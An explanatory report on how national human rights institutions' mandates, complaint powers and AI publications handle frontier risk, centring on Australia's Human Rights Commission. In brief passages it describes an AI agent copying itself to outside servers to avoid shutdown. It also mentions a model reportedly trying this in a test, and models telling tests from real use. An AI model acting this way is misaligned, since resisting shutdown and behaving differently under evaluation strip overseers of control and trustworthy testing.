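# National human rights institutions' guidance on AI and whether it addresses frontier risk

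## What national human rights institutions do and what frontier AI risk means

A national human rights institution (NHRI) is an independent body that a state creates, by statute or in its constitution, to promote and protect human rights. About 115 countries have one that at least partly meets the international standard. NHRIs include commissions, ombudsmen, research institutes and advisory councils. Since about 2018, NHRIs and equality bodies (public bodies that enforce or promote anti-discrimination law) have published reports, guidance and submissions on artificial intelligence, mostly about discrimination, privacy, automated decisions and remedies. In the same years, governments began to worry about frontier risk, which is the risk that somebody might use a very capable AI model to cause mass deaths, or that the people running such a model might lose control of it. Whether NHRIs address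 this risk depends partly on what they exist to do.

### The Paris Principles and accreditation

In 1991 the existing national institutions organised a workshop in Paris, under the UN Commission on Human Rights, and drafted minimum standards for such bodies. Independent experts, non-governmental organisations and several governments took part, but the legal scholar Repetto (2026), in *Reframing the Systemic Dimension of Fundamental Rights*, describes the process as largely self-regulatory. The standards, known as the Paris Principles, are annexed to the UN General Assembly's *National institutions for the promotion and protection of human rights* (1993). The Assembly's endorsement did not oblige states to create an institution, but it gave the text considerable authority.

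The Principles require an institution to have "as broad a mandate as possible", set out in a constitution or statute. Its membership should reflect society, including trade unions, professional associations, universities and schools of religious or philosophical thought. Government departments may take part only as advisers. The institution also needs its own staff and premises, enough funding to stay free of government financial control, and members with fixed terms.

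Two of the working rules bear directly on AI. An NHRI may take up any question within its competence without a referral from a minister, so it could choose to write about language models and engineered pandemics, provided it could tie the subject to human rights. It should also be able to "obtain any information and any documents necessary for assessing situations" within its competence. Read literally, that could include a developer's safety tests, though national law determines whether a company would have to hand them over.

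Other NHRIs judge whether an institution meets the standard. The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) has a Sub-Committee on Accreditation with four members, one from each of its regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia and the Pacific, and Europe). The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) is its secretariat. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Activities of the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions* (2024), the sub-committee awards A status for full compliance and B status for partial compliance, and reviews institutions with A status every five years. It can also defer a decision, or open a special review when an institution's circumstances change. It must give an institution a year to submit evidence before downgrading it. Outsiders can also make submissions, and they made 97 about 27 institutions between October 2022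 and June 2024. Over that period the sub-committee recommended A status for 39 institutions and B status for four, and recommended removing the status of the institutions of Myanmar and the Russian Federation.

Institutions with A status can vote and hold office in GANHRI, while those with B status can attend its meetings but not vote, according to the Asia Pacific Forum's *Guide to the international accreditation process*. A status also brings wider rights to take part in the UN's human rights bodies. Losing it can take a long time. The sub-committee first formally raised concerns about India's commission in 2011 and recommended downgrading it in March 2025. GANHRI rejected the commission's challenge that December, and the final review was then postponed from March to November 2026, according to Front Line Defenders' *Joint Submission to GANHRI Regarding Review of the Accreditation Status*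 (2026), signed by human rights organisations critical of the commission.

Accreditation is based on an institution's independence, mandate, make-up and general performance, so A status does not show whether anyone on the staff understands AI.

The UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2026 Goal 16* (2026) counts 89 countries with a fully compliant NHRI in 2025 and another 26 with a partially compliant one. The 89 make up 46 per cent of UN member and observer states and hold 55 per cent of the world's population. The number of countries with a fully compliant institution was 70 in 2015, but it did not grow between 2024 and 2025. Counts of institutions are slightly higher than counts of countries, partly because the United Kingdom has three, for Great Britain, Northern Ireland and Scotland. The UN Human Rights Council listed 118 institutions in mid-2024, and GANHRI gives 119 in its annual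 report for 2025.

### What the institutions can do

Repetto describes four main forms of NHRI, and a paper on AI will look different depending on which kind wrote it. Commissions, found in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, have a broad mandate and may hold public inquiries and receive complaints. Advisory committees, which follow the pattern France set in 1984, bring many social groups together to advise the government and do not handle individual cases. An ombudsperson is usually a single official who supervises the public administration. Institutes, such as those of Denmark, Germany and Norway, consist almost entirely of experts who research, advise and train, and they have little or no direct part in protecting individuals.

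All NHRIs give advice: they examine bills and existing laws and recommend changes, whether or not the government asked. Many also hold inquiries, in which they choose a subject, gather evidence and publish their findings. NHRIs also monitor whether a state is meeting its human rights obligations. Under some treaties this is an ongoing duty, which involves visiting prisons or overseeing disability rights. All NHRIs also do some public education.

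In a few states, including Poland and Portugal, the national human rights institution (NHRI) can ask a constitutional court to review a law. Elsewhere, an NHRI may appear as amicus curiae, an outsider who offers the judges information or argument. NHRIs did this in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland*, a climate case that the European Court of Human Rights decided in April 2024, so they have already argued in court about a harm that is global, diffuse and partly in the future.

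The UN General Assembly let each state decide whether its institution may hear complaints, and allowed for binding decisions only "within the limits prescribed by the law". Most NHRIs cannot issue binding orders. They usually publish recommendations, which governments and companies are free to ignore.

Repetto sees a useful side to that weakness. Courts act case by case after a violation, and he cites new technologies as an area where harm to rights is often too structural for a lawsuit to address. An NHRI's core purpose is prevention, so it looks for patterns and tries to change law and policy before there are victims. In theory this suits frontier risk fairly well, since nobody would want to wait for the first case. But Repetto also says that NHRIs are weak beside political majorities, compete with the courts, and depend heavily on the international system. He points to a growing number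 of scholars who want to revise the Paris Principles so that NHRIs can investigate corporations as well as public authorities. Limited power to investigate corporations is a large gap for AI, because private companies build nearly all of the most capable models.

### Neighbouring bodies

Four other kinds of public body work close by, and readers often confuse them with NHRIs.

An equality body has a narrower mandate than an NHRI and deals only with discrimination. In some countries, the same institution does both jobs. *NHRI Accreditation Status and Mandates* (2025), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), lists the Danish, Irish and Dutch institutions in both roles, while Sweden has an Institute for Human Rights and a separate Equality Ombudsman.

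An ombudsman deals with maladministration, meaning unfair or incompetent treatment by public authorities. In 23 of the 36 European states with an accredited NHRI, the same institution does both jobs, according to the *CDDH Report on its examination of the implementation of Recommendation CM/Rec(2019)6* (2026), from the Council of Europe's steering committee for human rights. The report adds that virtually all European NHRIs hold several mandates. Croatia's Ombudswoman, for example, handles complaints about the administration, inspects places of detention, enforces equal treatment, protects whistleblowers and has a role under the EU's AI Act. Repetto reads the Paris Principles as an attempt to avoid combining mandates in this way. An office with that many duties has to divide its attention among them, which leaves less for a new subject.

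Data protection authorities supervise how organisations handle personal data, and many can give orders and impose fines, which NHRIs usually cannot. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT. It acted on data protection grounds, however, and such authorities have little basis for acting on dangers that do not involve personal data.

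AI safety institutes, the newest of the four, are government technical bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Britain set up the first in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. It is not a regulator, and its staff examine models largely by agreement with the developers. It has the engineers and the access to models that an NHRI would need to test a claim about frontier risk itself, but it has no human rights mandate.

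### What counts as frontier risk

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. For example, a single large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT can draft a letter, summarise a medical record and write software. NHRIs have more often written about narrower systems, such as a program that scores benefit claims. An investigator looking at such a system can identify a decision, a person it affected and an authority responsible for it. With a general-purpose model, none of these may exist yet when the developer makes the important choices.

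*Catastrophic misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm. For example, a person with little laboratory training might try to grow a dangerous virus, describe each failed step to a model, and follow its corrections until the culture works.

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. For example, an AI agent that runs a company's servers could find out that engineers plan to shut it down and respond by copying itself to outside machines, where the engineers cannot trace every copy.

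In this report, frontier risk covers both of these dangers when they come from the most capable general-purpose models. It excludes other serious problems, such as biased hiring software, a faked video of a politician or a chatbot that gives one user terrible advice, even if a frontier model is the cause.

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged these dangers by signing the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, which warned of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Since then, the case for concern has rested more on test results and less on conjecture. The second International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries, was published in February 2026. It reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models during 2025, and that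 the companies' own tests could not rule out the models giving novices real help in making biological weapons. It also found that models more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous behaviour harder to find before release. These findings concern what models can do and do not establish how likely a catastrophe is. They were enough to make the subject part of ordinary government business, and in September 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights also issued a warning.

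### Grading a document

NHRI publications differ so much in length and purpose that a yes-or-no answer on whether they address frontier risk would be misleading. A five-grade scale distinguishes them better.

| Grade | What the authors do with frontier risk |
|---|---|
| Silent | They do not refer to catastrophic misuse or loss of control at all |
| Expressly set aside | They name the risk and decline to deal with it, for example as out of scope or as a distraction from present harms |
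| Mentioned | They name it in passing and do not explain it |
| Analysed | They explain how the harm could come about, or which rights it would affect |
| Met with recommendations | They ask a government, company or other body to do something about it |

Each document gets the grade of its highest-graded passage. The scale is a little uneven, because authors who explain why they leave the subject out may have thought about it harder than authors who only mention the word "existential" in passing.

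Grading begins with the full text, because a summary or press release can easily omit a single relevant paragraph. The reader then searches every document for the same terms, which cover the technology (general-purpose, foundation model, frontier, large language model, generative) and the harm (catastrophic, existential, biological, nuclear, cyberattack, loss of control, superintelligence). Each match must be read in context, because "control" in a human rights paper usually means a person's control over their own data, and "cyberattack" often means a leak of records. A chapter on ChatGPT may discuss bias in language models at length without addressing frontier risk. Finally, the reader notes the document's date and the question it was written to answer.

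An institution's silence on frontier risk is weak evidence of what it thinks. If a parliamentary committee asks about bias in recruitment software, a good submission will keep to that topic. The institution may also believe that frontier risk is a matter for a safety institute, or have no one able to write about it. Money is short too. GANHRI heard from 33 member institutions about the threats they face and found persistent budget constraints, legal barriers and harassment, according to its *UN experts call on States to protect NHRIs highlighted from growing threats*. But if an institution had an open invitation to name the gravest risks of AI, and years in which to do it, leaving out frontier risk does at least show its priorities.

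The dividing line for dates is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Before then, few people outside the field had used a large language model, no government had an AI safety institute, and the AI that human rights commissions dealt with was mostly software for sorting and scoring people. An earlier author could still have raised catastrophic AI risk, since large language models already existed and philosophers and computer scientists had argued about the risk for years. But it was normal for a report in 2020 to leave out loss of control, whereas a 2026 document about AI in general that leaves it out needs some other explanation.

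## How mandates and complaints powers set the agenda

When a parliament founds an NHRI, it decides which complaints the staff must take up, whom they can question and what action they can take at the end of a case. In Australia, Great Britain and South Korea, those choices steer the staff towards discrimination and unfair official decisions, regardless of what anyone at the institution thinks about AI.

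### Three founding statutes

The broad mandate in the Paris Principles gives institutions more room to advise than to take up violations. The UN General Assembly let them advise on "any matters concerning the promotion and protection of human rights", which can include a danger that lies wholly in the future. They can take up a violation only after somebody has violated a right.

Australia's parliament gave the Australian Human Rights Commission a broad mandate to give advice but a narrower one to handle complaints. Under the *Australian Human Rights Commission Act 1986* (version current to June 2026), the Commission may advise the minister, without being asked, on what laws Parliament should pass or what the federal government should do about human rights. It may also do research, publish guidelines and intervene in court cases with the court's permission. The human rights covered are mainly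 those in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which include the right to life.

However, the Commission can inquire into a violation only if it involves an "act" or "practice" as defined by statute, which means something done for the federal government, under federal law, or inside a territory. The definition of a territory excludes the Australian Capital Territory and the Northern Territory, where nearly all territory residents live. The Commission therefore normally cannot inquire into a private company that violates someone's rights in Sydney, but it could if the same conduct occurred on Norfolk Island, which has about 2,000 people.

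Discrimination law goes much further. Four federal statutes forbid discrimination on the basis of race, sex, disability and age, and they bind private employers. If the Commission does not resolve a complaint, the complainant can go to court. The Commission can also issue court-enforceable compliance notices on sex discrimination. Its membership reflects the same emphasis on discrimination. Four of the eight members have the word "discrimination" in their titles, and apart from the President, only the Human Rights Commissioner has a general portfolio.

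The *Equality Act 2006* gave Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission a more forward-looking remit. The Commission must promote the understanding and protection of human rights, including rights beyond those in the European Convention on Human Rights. It must also identify changes in society that "are expected to occur" and are relevant to its duties, and publish a progress report every five years. It may hold an inquiry into any matter related to those duties. According to the Department of Trade and Industry's explanatory notes to the *Equality Act 2006* (2006), an inquiry can cover a theme, an industry or named organisations, and the Commission's general work on human rights can extend to businesses. On this wording, the Commission could open an inquiry into AI developers and the protection of life.

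The British commission's enforcement powers are much narrower. It can investigate a suspected offender, demand an action plan or seek an injunction only over breaches of equality law, and it can normally give legal help only in equality cases.

South Korea's legislature separated the two subjects more plainly. People can complain that a state agency, local government or detention facility has violated their constitutional rights, according to the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's *How to File a Complaint*. They can complain about a private company or individual only for discrimination. The law protects Korean citizens and foreigners living in Korea, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation of the *National Human Rights Commission of Korea Act*.

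| | Australia | Great Britain | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone complain to the commission that a private company violated human rights? | Only in unusual cases, such as conduct in some territories | No, the commission does not decide individual complaints | No |
| Can someone complain of discrimination by a private company? | Yes, and go to court if conciliation fails | Yes, to a court or tribunal, sometimes with the commission's help | Yes |
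| Can the commission start an inquiry without a complaint? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A complaint about hiring software

Suppose a 58-year-old bookkeeper in Brisbane applies to a large employer five times, and each time its screening software rejects her within minutes. She suspects that the software marks down applicants with long careers, and she complains of age discrimination to the Australian Human Rights Commission.

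The President of the Commission looks into the complaint and tries to settle it. The President can require the employer to hand over information and can call both sides to a conference. The complaint may settle with a payment or a change to the software. If it does not, the President terminates it and the bookkeeper can apply to a federal court, which can order compensation. Other rejected applicants could join her in a representative complaint. The Commission can also inquire separately into systemic discrimination, meaning a practice that affects a whole group.

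This is harder than it sounds, because the bookkeeper may never learn that a program rejected her, and the employer may not know how the supplier's model ranks people. But the procedure covers every part of her case, because she has suffered a loss, age is a protected characteristic, and the employer is in Australia.

In Britain she would go to an employment tribunal, and the commission might provide a lawyer. It helped fund the case of Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black Uber Eats courier who lost access to the company's app after repeated facial recognition checks. He received a settlement in 2024. If the commission suspected a wider practice, it could also investigate the employer.

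The Korean commission has already dealt with a hiring case on this scale, though it involved no software. After receiving complaints, it investigated ten private universities, as Asia Economy reported in *Educational Discrimination Must Be Improved in Private University Staff Hiring*. It recommended that they stop imposing educational requirements a job did not need and stop letting interviewers see which university an applicant had attended. According to the National Human Rights Commission of Korea, its staff can review documents and visit sites, and a settlement through its conciliation committee has the same force as one reached in court.

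Some employment complaints are still rejected without an investigation. Jeong reports in *Employment Discrimination at In-guk-gong Not Subject to Investigation* that the Korean commission dismissed a civic group's complaint against the corporation running Incheon airport as outside its investigative remit. The group had said the corporation treated some of its workers unfairly compared with regular employees and job seekers.

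### A complaint about a model that might escape

Suppose the bookkeeper reads that a California laboratory's newest model tried to copy itself to an outside server during a test, and she asks the Australian Commission to act before a model succeeds.

An escaped AI model would endanger people of every age and sex, so someone who complains about that danger has no protected characteristic to rely on under discrimination law. She therefore cannot use the complaints process that can lead to court.

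A complainant could instead allege a human rights violation. Under the Australian Act, the complaint must come from a person "aggrieved" by the act or practice, or from someone acting for them. A danger she shares with the entire population may not make her "aggrieved". South Korea's rule is broader, because any person or organisation that knows of a violation can petition the commission, according to the copy of the law held by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency.

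A more serious obstacle is that the company's conduct is not an "act" that the Australian Commission can look into, because the company trained its model in California and did not do so for the Australian government or under Australian law. In Korea, the complaint would fail because the company is not a state body. In Britain, the Human Rights Act binds only public authorities. Even if the model escaped and people in Brisbane died, the company's conduct in California would still fall outside the Australian definition of an "act".

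A good lawyer would direct the complaint at the Australian government instead, to avoid the problem of jurisdiction. The statute defines an act to include a failure to act, so the bookkeeper could argue that the government violated her rights by leaving foreign models unregulated. She would still have to persuade the Commission that human rights law obliges a state to guard against this danger.

The Commission could also decline the complaint if it found that the complaint lacked substance, had no reasonable prospect of being settled by conciliation, or could be handled better by another statutory authority. Conciliation is poorly suited to a possible catastrophe because the bookkeeper cannot settle on behalf of everyone else at risk. The Commission has two months to decide whether to inquire, and it may well use that time to look for a more suitable body.

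Lack of jurisdiction is a bigger obstacle than the lack of harm so far. According to the Department of Trade and Industry, Britain's commission can go to court over a possible future breach of Convention rights if the breach would have victims. The Australian Commission can inquire into conduct that "may be" inconsistent with a human right. But the remedies suit past injuries better. When the Australian Commission finds a violation, it can recommend compensation, or steps to stop the conduct from continuing or happening again.

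If the commission went ahead anyway, it could require a person or company to produce documents. The fine for not complying is ten penalty units, which is a few thousand Australian dollars for an individual. A company with no staff or property in Australia could probably ignore the demand. If the documents did arrive, somebody would have to work out whether the model had a general tendency to copy itself or had merely followed a hint in the test's instructions. An engineer at an AI safety institute might be able to tell, but a conciliation officer who handles employment disputes would need outside help.

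National security law also limits what evidence the commissions can obtain. Australia's Attorney-General can certify that disclosure would harm security, defence or international relations, and the Commission then cannot demand the information. A certificate can even stop it from asking whether a document exists. The Commission also may not inquire into the intelligence agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, which leads the government's work on cyber security. Under Schedule 2 of the *Equality Act 2006*, the British commission's inquiries likewise may not consider human rights matters concerning an intelligence service. This restriction covers GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, but not the AI Security Institute, which is part of an ordinary government department.

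Even if the bookkeeper's complaint overcame these obstacles, the Commission could not order the government to regulate anything or the laboratory to stop. It could send the minister a report with recommendations.

### The scandals that set the agenda

There was nowhere to take complaints of this second kind, but governments gave people many reasons to make the first kind. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian welfare agency ran a debt recovery scheme known as robodebt. A program took each person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The agency then demanded money back and left the person to prove that the debt was wrong.

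The government conceded in court in November 2019 that it could not lawfully establish a debt this way. In 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million to 373,000 people. Brookes, in *National rights law needed to reduce AI risk*, puts the resulting settlement at A$1.8 billion. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, called the scheme "crude and cruel", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

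In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused parents of cheating on childcare benefits. It could reclaim a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. An early official estimate was about 26,000 wronged parents, and the count later rose. The authority also used a risk model that treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and that December the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for discriminatory and unlawful use of data. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took up the affair as a discrimination issue, and in 2022 it found strong indications that the tax authority had singled out parents of foreign origin.

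Another Dutch program, SyRI (System Risk Indication), searched for likely benefit and tax fraud. The law behind it let officials combine 17 categories of personal data, including work, housing, debts and benefits. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the risk model worked. Civil society groups and a trade union federation had challenged the law itself, so they did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged any particular person.

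The technology in these cases was simple compared with current models. Robodebt barely involved AI, since its central step was a division by 26. But the cases were well suited to human rights institutions because a public authority had harmed identifiable people, many of them poor, and investigators could read the files and question the officials. Sadler reported in *Act now on tech to avoid another robodebt* (2021) that preventing a repeat of Robodebt was a key reason for the Australian Commission's large report on technology that year.

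Robodebt also influenced the remedy that the Australian Commission later sought. In 2023 it proposed a national Human Rights Act that would require public authorities to respect fairness and other rights in every decision, automated or not. According to Brookes, the Commission suggested that such a law could have helped to stop the scheme. It probably could have, but an obligation on public authorities would have little effect on a private laboratory's decision to train or release a model.

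The scandals explain much about what institutions wrote in 2020 and 2021, when the events were recent and few people had used a chatbot. They explain less each year, since institutions could keep working on welfare algorithms and still notice that the technology had changed.

### Money, staff and political pressure

Work on any new subject has to share a small budget with existing work. NHRIs in almost half of EU member states lack enough resources for the work they already do, according to *State of the rule of law in Europe* (2026), a compilation of members' reports by the European network of these institutions (ENNHRI). Finland's institution lost part of its budget in wider public spending cuts. Estonia's parliament did not support a budget increase for the country's institution for 2026 despite a growing number of petitions, and Croatia's institution has had no permanent offices since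 2020.

Governments have meanwhile given the same bodies more to do. ENNHRI counts 15 EU states in which one of its members has a role under the AI Act. Seven of those are among the 12 states where the institution reports a structural lack of resources. Greece's commission warned that such technical mandates need more specialised staff. The institutions are reporting on their own funding and may overstate the shortage, but the added duties are a matter of public record.

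Institutions also face problems other than funding. In ten EU states, recommendations from members of the network received inadequate follow-up, and Slovenia's ombudsman counted more than 100 that the authorities had not carried out. In five states, institutions had trouble getting information or access to the authorities, mainly because officials would not release classified material. Institutions working on frontier risk would soon face the same problem.

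Ten NHRIs in the EU reported threats or attacks during 2025. Critics misrepresented the Irish commission as a "state-funded NGO", and Croatia's institution reported defamatory statements by the prime minister. A man physically attacked an Austrian ombudsman during a public consultation day. Outside Europe the pressure can be more severe. In April 2026 two UN experts warned of unfounded prosecutions and of threats that extend to the families of staff (UN Special Rapporteur on human rights defenders, *UN experts raise concern about increasing attacks on National Human Rights Institutions*, 2026).

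An institution whose critics call it a waste of money has a reason to avoid subjects that sound speculative. A warning about runaway AI would have been easy to ridicule in 2021, though less so now. This motive is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that it has shaped what institutions publish about AI.

### How much the law explains

The law is almost the only reason complaints work does not address frontier risk. Even a commissioner deeply worried about loss of control could not turn the bookkeeper's letter into a case against a Californian company. Law and geography together explain much of the lack of formal investigations, because even a commission with wide powers of inquiry would struggle to get documents from abroad.

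Most of what NHRIs have produced on AI consists of reports, submissions and guidance, which, unlike complaints, don't require a victim, a protected characteristic or jurisdiction over the company. In 2021, the Australian Commission made 38 recommendations that covered private companies as well as government and called for a new AI safety commissioner. Few of those companies could have been the target of a human rights complaint. The Commission went well beyond its complaints remit when it saw a reason to, so the remit cannot be why an advisory paper leaves out frontier risk, and the omission is mostly a choice, although not always a deliberate one.

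Caseload might explain the choice of topics. People who deal with discrimination every day will tend to see AI as a source of more discrimination, and the complaints they receive give them examples to write about. But the French-style advisory committees that Repetto describes have no such caseload, and the French committee's 2022 opinion on AI still concentrated on subjects such as biometric surveillance, social scoring and automated decisions. This suggests that an institution can arrive at the usual topics without receiving complaints, though the opinion is only a partial test because it came seven months before ChatGPT's release.

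A shortage of expertise would explain shallow treatment of frontier risk better than it would explain silence. Few human rights lawyers can judge a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and a cautious institution will not want to repeat claims it cannot check. But it could get help from people who can check them. The British commission is allowed to arrange for others to do research on its behalf, and the Australian one is allowed to work with and consult outside specialists. Governments have also begun to publish joint scientific assessments of these risks, so an institution no longer needs to run its own tests to write a careful page about them.

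Lack of money mainly limits how many papers an institution can write, and has less effect on what goes into them. Adding a paragraph on catastrophic misuse to a paper that staff are already writing would take perhaps a few days. A full inquiry would take far more work, and a tight budget could rule it out. The Australian Commission also has a statutory duty to work efficiently and for the greatest possible benefit of the people of Australia. Its members could reasonably conclude that another investigation of welfare software would do more good than a paper on a danger that other public bodies understand better. If that was the reasoning, the Commission could have explained it in a sentence or two.

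Professional outlook seems to explain much of the rest, though it is difficult to measure. Edward Santow, who was Australia's Human Rights Commissioner when the 2021 report came out, told Sadler that "on the whole, AI doesn't allow us to do wholly new things". He thought it let people do familiar things in new ways, so existing regulators needed to update their knowledge. One interview cannot represent a whole profession, and his description fit most AI in use at the time. His example was a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans, where the regulator already knows what fair lending looks like and has to learn how the algorithm works. No regulator has comparable experience with a model that can help a novice grow a virus, or one that copies itself to another company's servers.

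## The Australian Human Rights Commission on AI, 2021 to 2026

Santow gave that interview about *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021), which he had helped to write. The Commission still treats the report's 38 recommendations as its main programme for AI. Since 2021, ministers and parliamentary committees have repeatedly asked what dangers AI poses to the country, and in 2024 they asked specifically about general-purpose models.

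### Three years of work on two subjects

The project took three years. According to the Australian Human Rights Commission's press release, it included a national survey, roundtables, formal submissions and face-to-face meetings with Australian and foreign experts. Santow carried out the work under the Commission's broad powers to research and advise, so he could start without a complaint.

Four major partners contributed expertise and resources: the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, the legal publisher LexisNexis and the University of Technology Sydney. A group of 12 experts met every quarter, advised on strategy and recommendations, and reviewed the text. Its members included Alan Finkel, who was Australia's Chief Scientist for most of the project, and Toby Walsh, a computer scientist known for campaigning against autonomous weapons. The Commission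 therefore had advisers it could have consulted about catastrophic risks from AI.

Farthing and colleagues examined the use of AI to make decisions about people, in areas such as welfare, recruitment and criminal justice, and whether people with disability can use digital communication technology. Accessibility takes up five of the 15 chapters, with recommendations on audio description, captions and cheaper broadband. This pairing is unusual for a report on AI, but it makes sense for a commission that enforces disability discrimination law.

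The report acknowledges that it leaves out other pressing issues. An endnote lists social media's effect on democracy, lethal autonomous weapons and the future of work, and refers readers to a December 2019 discussion paper for the rest. Autonomous weapons are the closest of these to frontier risk, because they raise the question of what happens when a machine can kill without a human decision. Walsh was in the expert group, so the Commission can hardly have overlooked the subject and must have chosen to leave it to others.

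In his foreword, Santow warned of "dystopian threats", by which he meant mass surveillance and unaccountable power in the hands of governments and companies. At its worst, he wrote, the use of AI "can result in unfairness or even discrimination". The Commission finished the report during the COVID-19 pandemic and discussed how AI could help with medical research and contact tracing, but that passage does not mention the possibility that AI could help somebody start a pandemic.

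### The test for an AI-informed decision

Most of the recommendations on AI depend on one term, *AI-informed decision making*. A case has to meet three conditions:

1. There is a decision, or a process for making one.
2. AI is a material factor in it.
3. The decision has a legal or similarly significant effect for an individual.

The third condition takes its wording from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which uses it to limit fully automated decisions. Unlike that limit, the full test also covers cases where a person makes the final decision, if AI made a material difference to it.

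The bookkeeper whose job applications were rejected by a screening program easily meets all three conditions. The employer decided not to interview her, the software was the main reason, and losing the chance of a job is a significant effect. A welfare agency that uses a program to help decide who owes it money would also be covered.

The test works badly for the model that copies itself to an outside server. The model has arguably decided something, but the decision is not about any individual, and its effects on people may come months later or never. The developer's earlier choice to train the model is certainly a decision, but AI may have played no material part in it, and it has no legal effect on anyone in particular.

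It is less clear whether the definition covers catastrophic misuse. If somebody followed a chatbot's advice on growing a virus and then released it, one could argue that AI was a material factor in a decision with very significant effects on individuals. But this reading stretches the definition a long way, and the accompanying safeguards would be useless. Farthing and colleagues wanted people to be told when AI had played a part in a decision, to get reasons for it and to have some way of challenging it. An attacker would not give victims notice or reasons, and challenging the decision would not undo the release of a virus.

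Two of the report's ideas come closer to frontier safety than the definition suggests. The report says organisations should test decision-making systems before using them in ways that could harm people, and keep monitoring them afterwards. Developers of the most capable models now do something similar when they test for dangerous abilities before release. The report applied the principle only to systems that help make decisions. Extending it to any model capable of serious harm would have been a small change to the text, although this is much easier to see now than it was in 2021.

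The other idea is a legal ban on "black box", or opaque, AI in private-sector decisions. Companies would have trouble using large language models for these decisions lawfully, because even the developers cannot fully explain why a model produced a given answer. A bank that let one approve loans would probably break such a law. The ban would not stop the bank from using the same model to write software, or the developer from training a far more capable successor. The report therefore addresses particular uses of general-purpose models, not their underlying abilities.

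Chapter 4 also has a passage on collective harm, which covers injury by AI to groups as well as individuals, but the report keeps a definition that depends on the effect on an individual. This matters little in a discrimination case, because a biased program harms a group by harming its members one at a time. A danger to everybody that has not yet affected anyone is much harder to fit within the definition.

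Their general definition of AI had a similar limitation. It came from an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and described AI as a machine-based system that works towards "human-defined objectives". Concerns about loss of control are largely about systems that end up pursuing objectives nobody defined. The OECD dropped the words "human-defined" when it revised its definition in November 2023.

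### Narrow AI and a forecast of 2030 to 2100

In section 4.2 of the report, Farthing and colleagues limited the project to "narrow AI", meaning systems that do specific tasks. They set aside artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could match people across a wide range of mental work, because they considered it speculative. An endnote gives forecasts for its arrival ranging from 2030 to 2100.

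Few human rights lawyers would have objected to this in March 2021, soon after robodebt and well before ChatGPT. The Human Rights and Technology Final Report also states what it leaves out, which many later reports do not.

The division into narrow and general AI left out models that fall between the two. GPT-3, which OpenAI had published in 2020, was a single model that could translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple code, although it did all of these unreliably. It was clearly not a general intelligence, but it was hard to call it narrow. Frontier risk mostly comes from models in this middle range. A model can help a novice through the steps of growing a virus without matching humans at everything, and an agent needs only some skill with computers to copy itself to another server.

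The forecast is also a weak reason to postpone the subject. Its earliest date, 2030, was only nine years away, and law reform in this field is slow. More than three years after the report was published, the Commission complained that the government had not implemented most of the recommendations. If a country needs most of a decade to regulate a technology, a one-in-ten chance that it arrives in nine years is a reason to start early. Even without believing that artificial general intelligence was likely by 2030, the Commission could have asked the government to assign someone to watch for it.

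### The AI Safety Commissioner

The Commission did propose an AI Safety Commissioner, who might have taken on that job. When the report reached Parliament, Sadler's *HRC calls for an AI Safety Commissioner* led with this proposal and the call to halt facial recognition and algorithms in important decisions until better protections exist.

The AI Safety Commissioner would be an independent statutory office with three main functions, according to Farthing and colleagues' summary. It would give government agencies and companies expert guidance on complying with the law and with ethical standards. It would help existing regulators build their technical knowledge. It would also monitor trends in AI use in Australia and overseas, and advise Parliament and policy makers on the risks and opportunities.

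These functions are advisory. The regulators for banking, privacy and employment would continue to police their own fields, with help from a technically competent office. This followed from Santow's view that existing regulators mainly needed to update their knowledge.

"Safety" had a broad, everyday meaning in the report that covered obeying the law, respecting rights and deserving public trust. Australia already had an eSafety Commissioner, who deals with online abuse, and the report cited that office's work on "safety by design" as an approach similar to its own. The word had acquired a more specialised meaning by the time Britain opened its AI Safety Institute, 32 months after the report's date.

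The commissioner might have dealt with frontier risk anyway, since an office that monitored overseas trends would almost certainly have noticed the Bletchley summit. But the monitoring function concerned the *use* of AI, and a dangerous ability may show up only in tests run before the public can use the model. None of the commissioner's three functions involved testing developers' models.

### An open question in 2023

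After ChatGPT's release, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked for views on how Australia should govern AI. One of its questions was which potential risks existing rules did not cover, with no limit on the kind of risk. Eight weeks before the Commission replied, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

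The Australian Human Rights Commission's *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (26 July 2023) opens its chapter on risks with the department's question. The chapter's ten sections are about privacy, neurotechnology, the metaverse, consumer chatbots, the environment, automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too much), misinformation and deepfakes, employment, algorithmic discrimination, and people with disability. None is about catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

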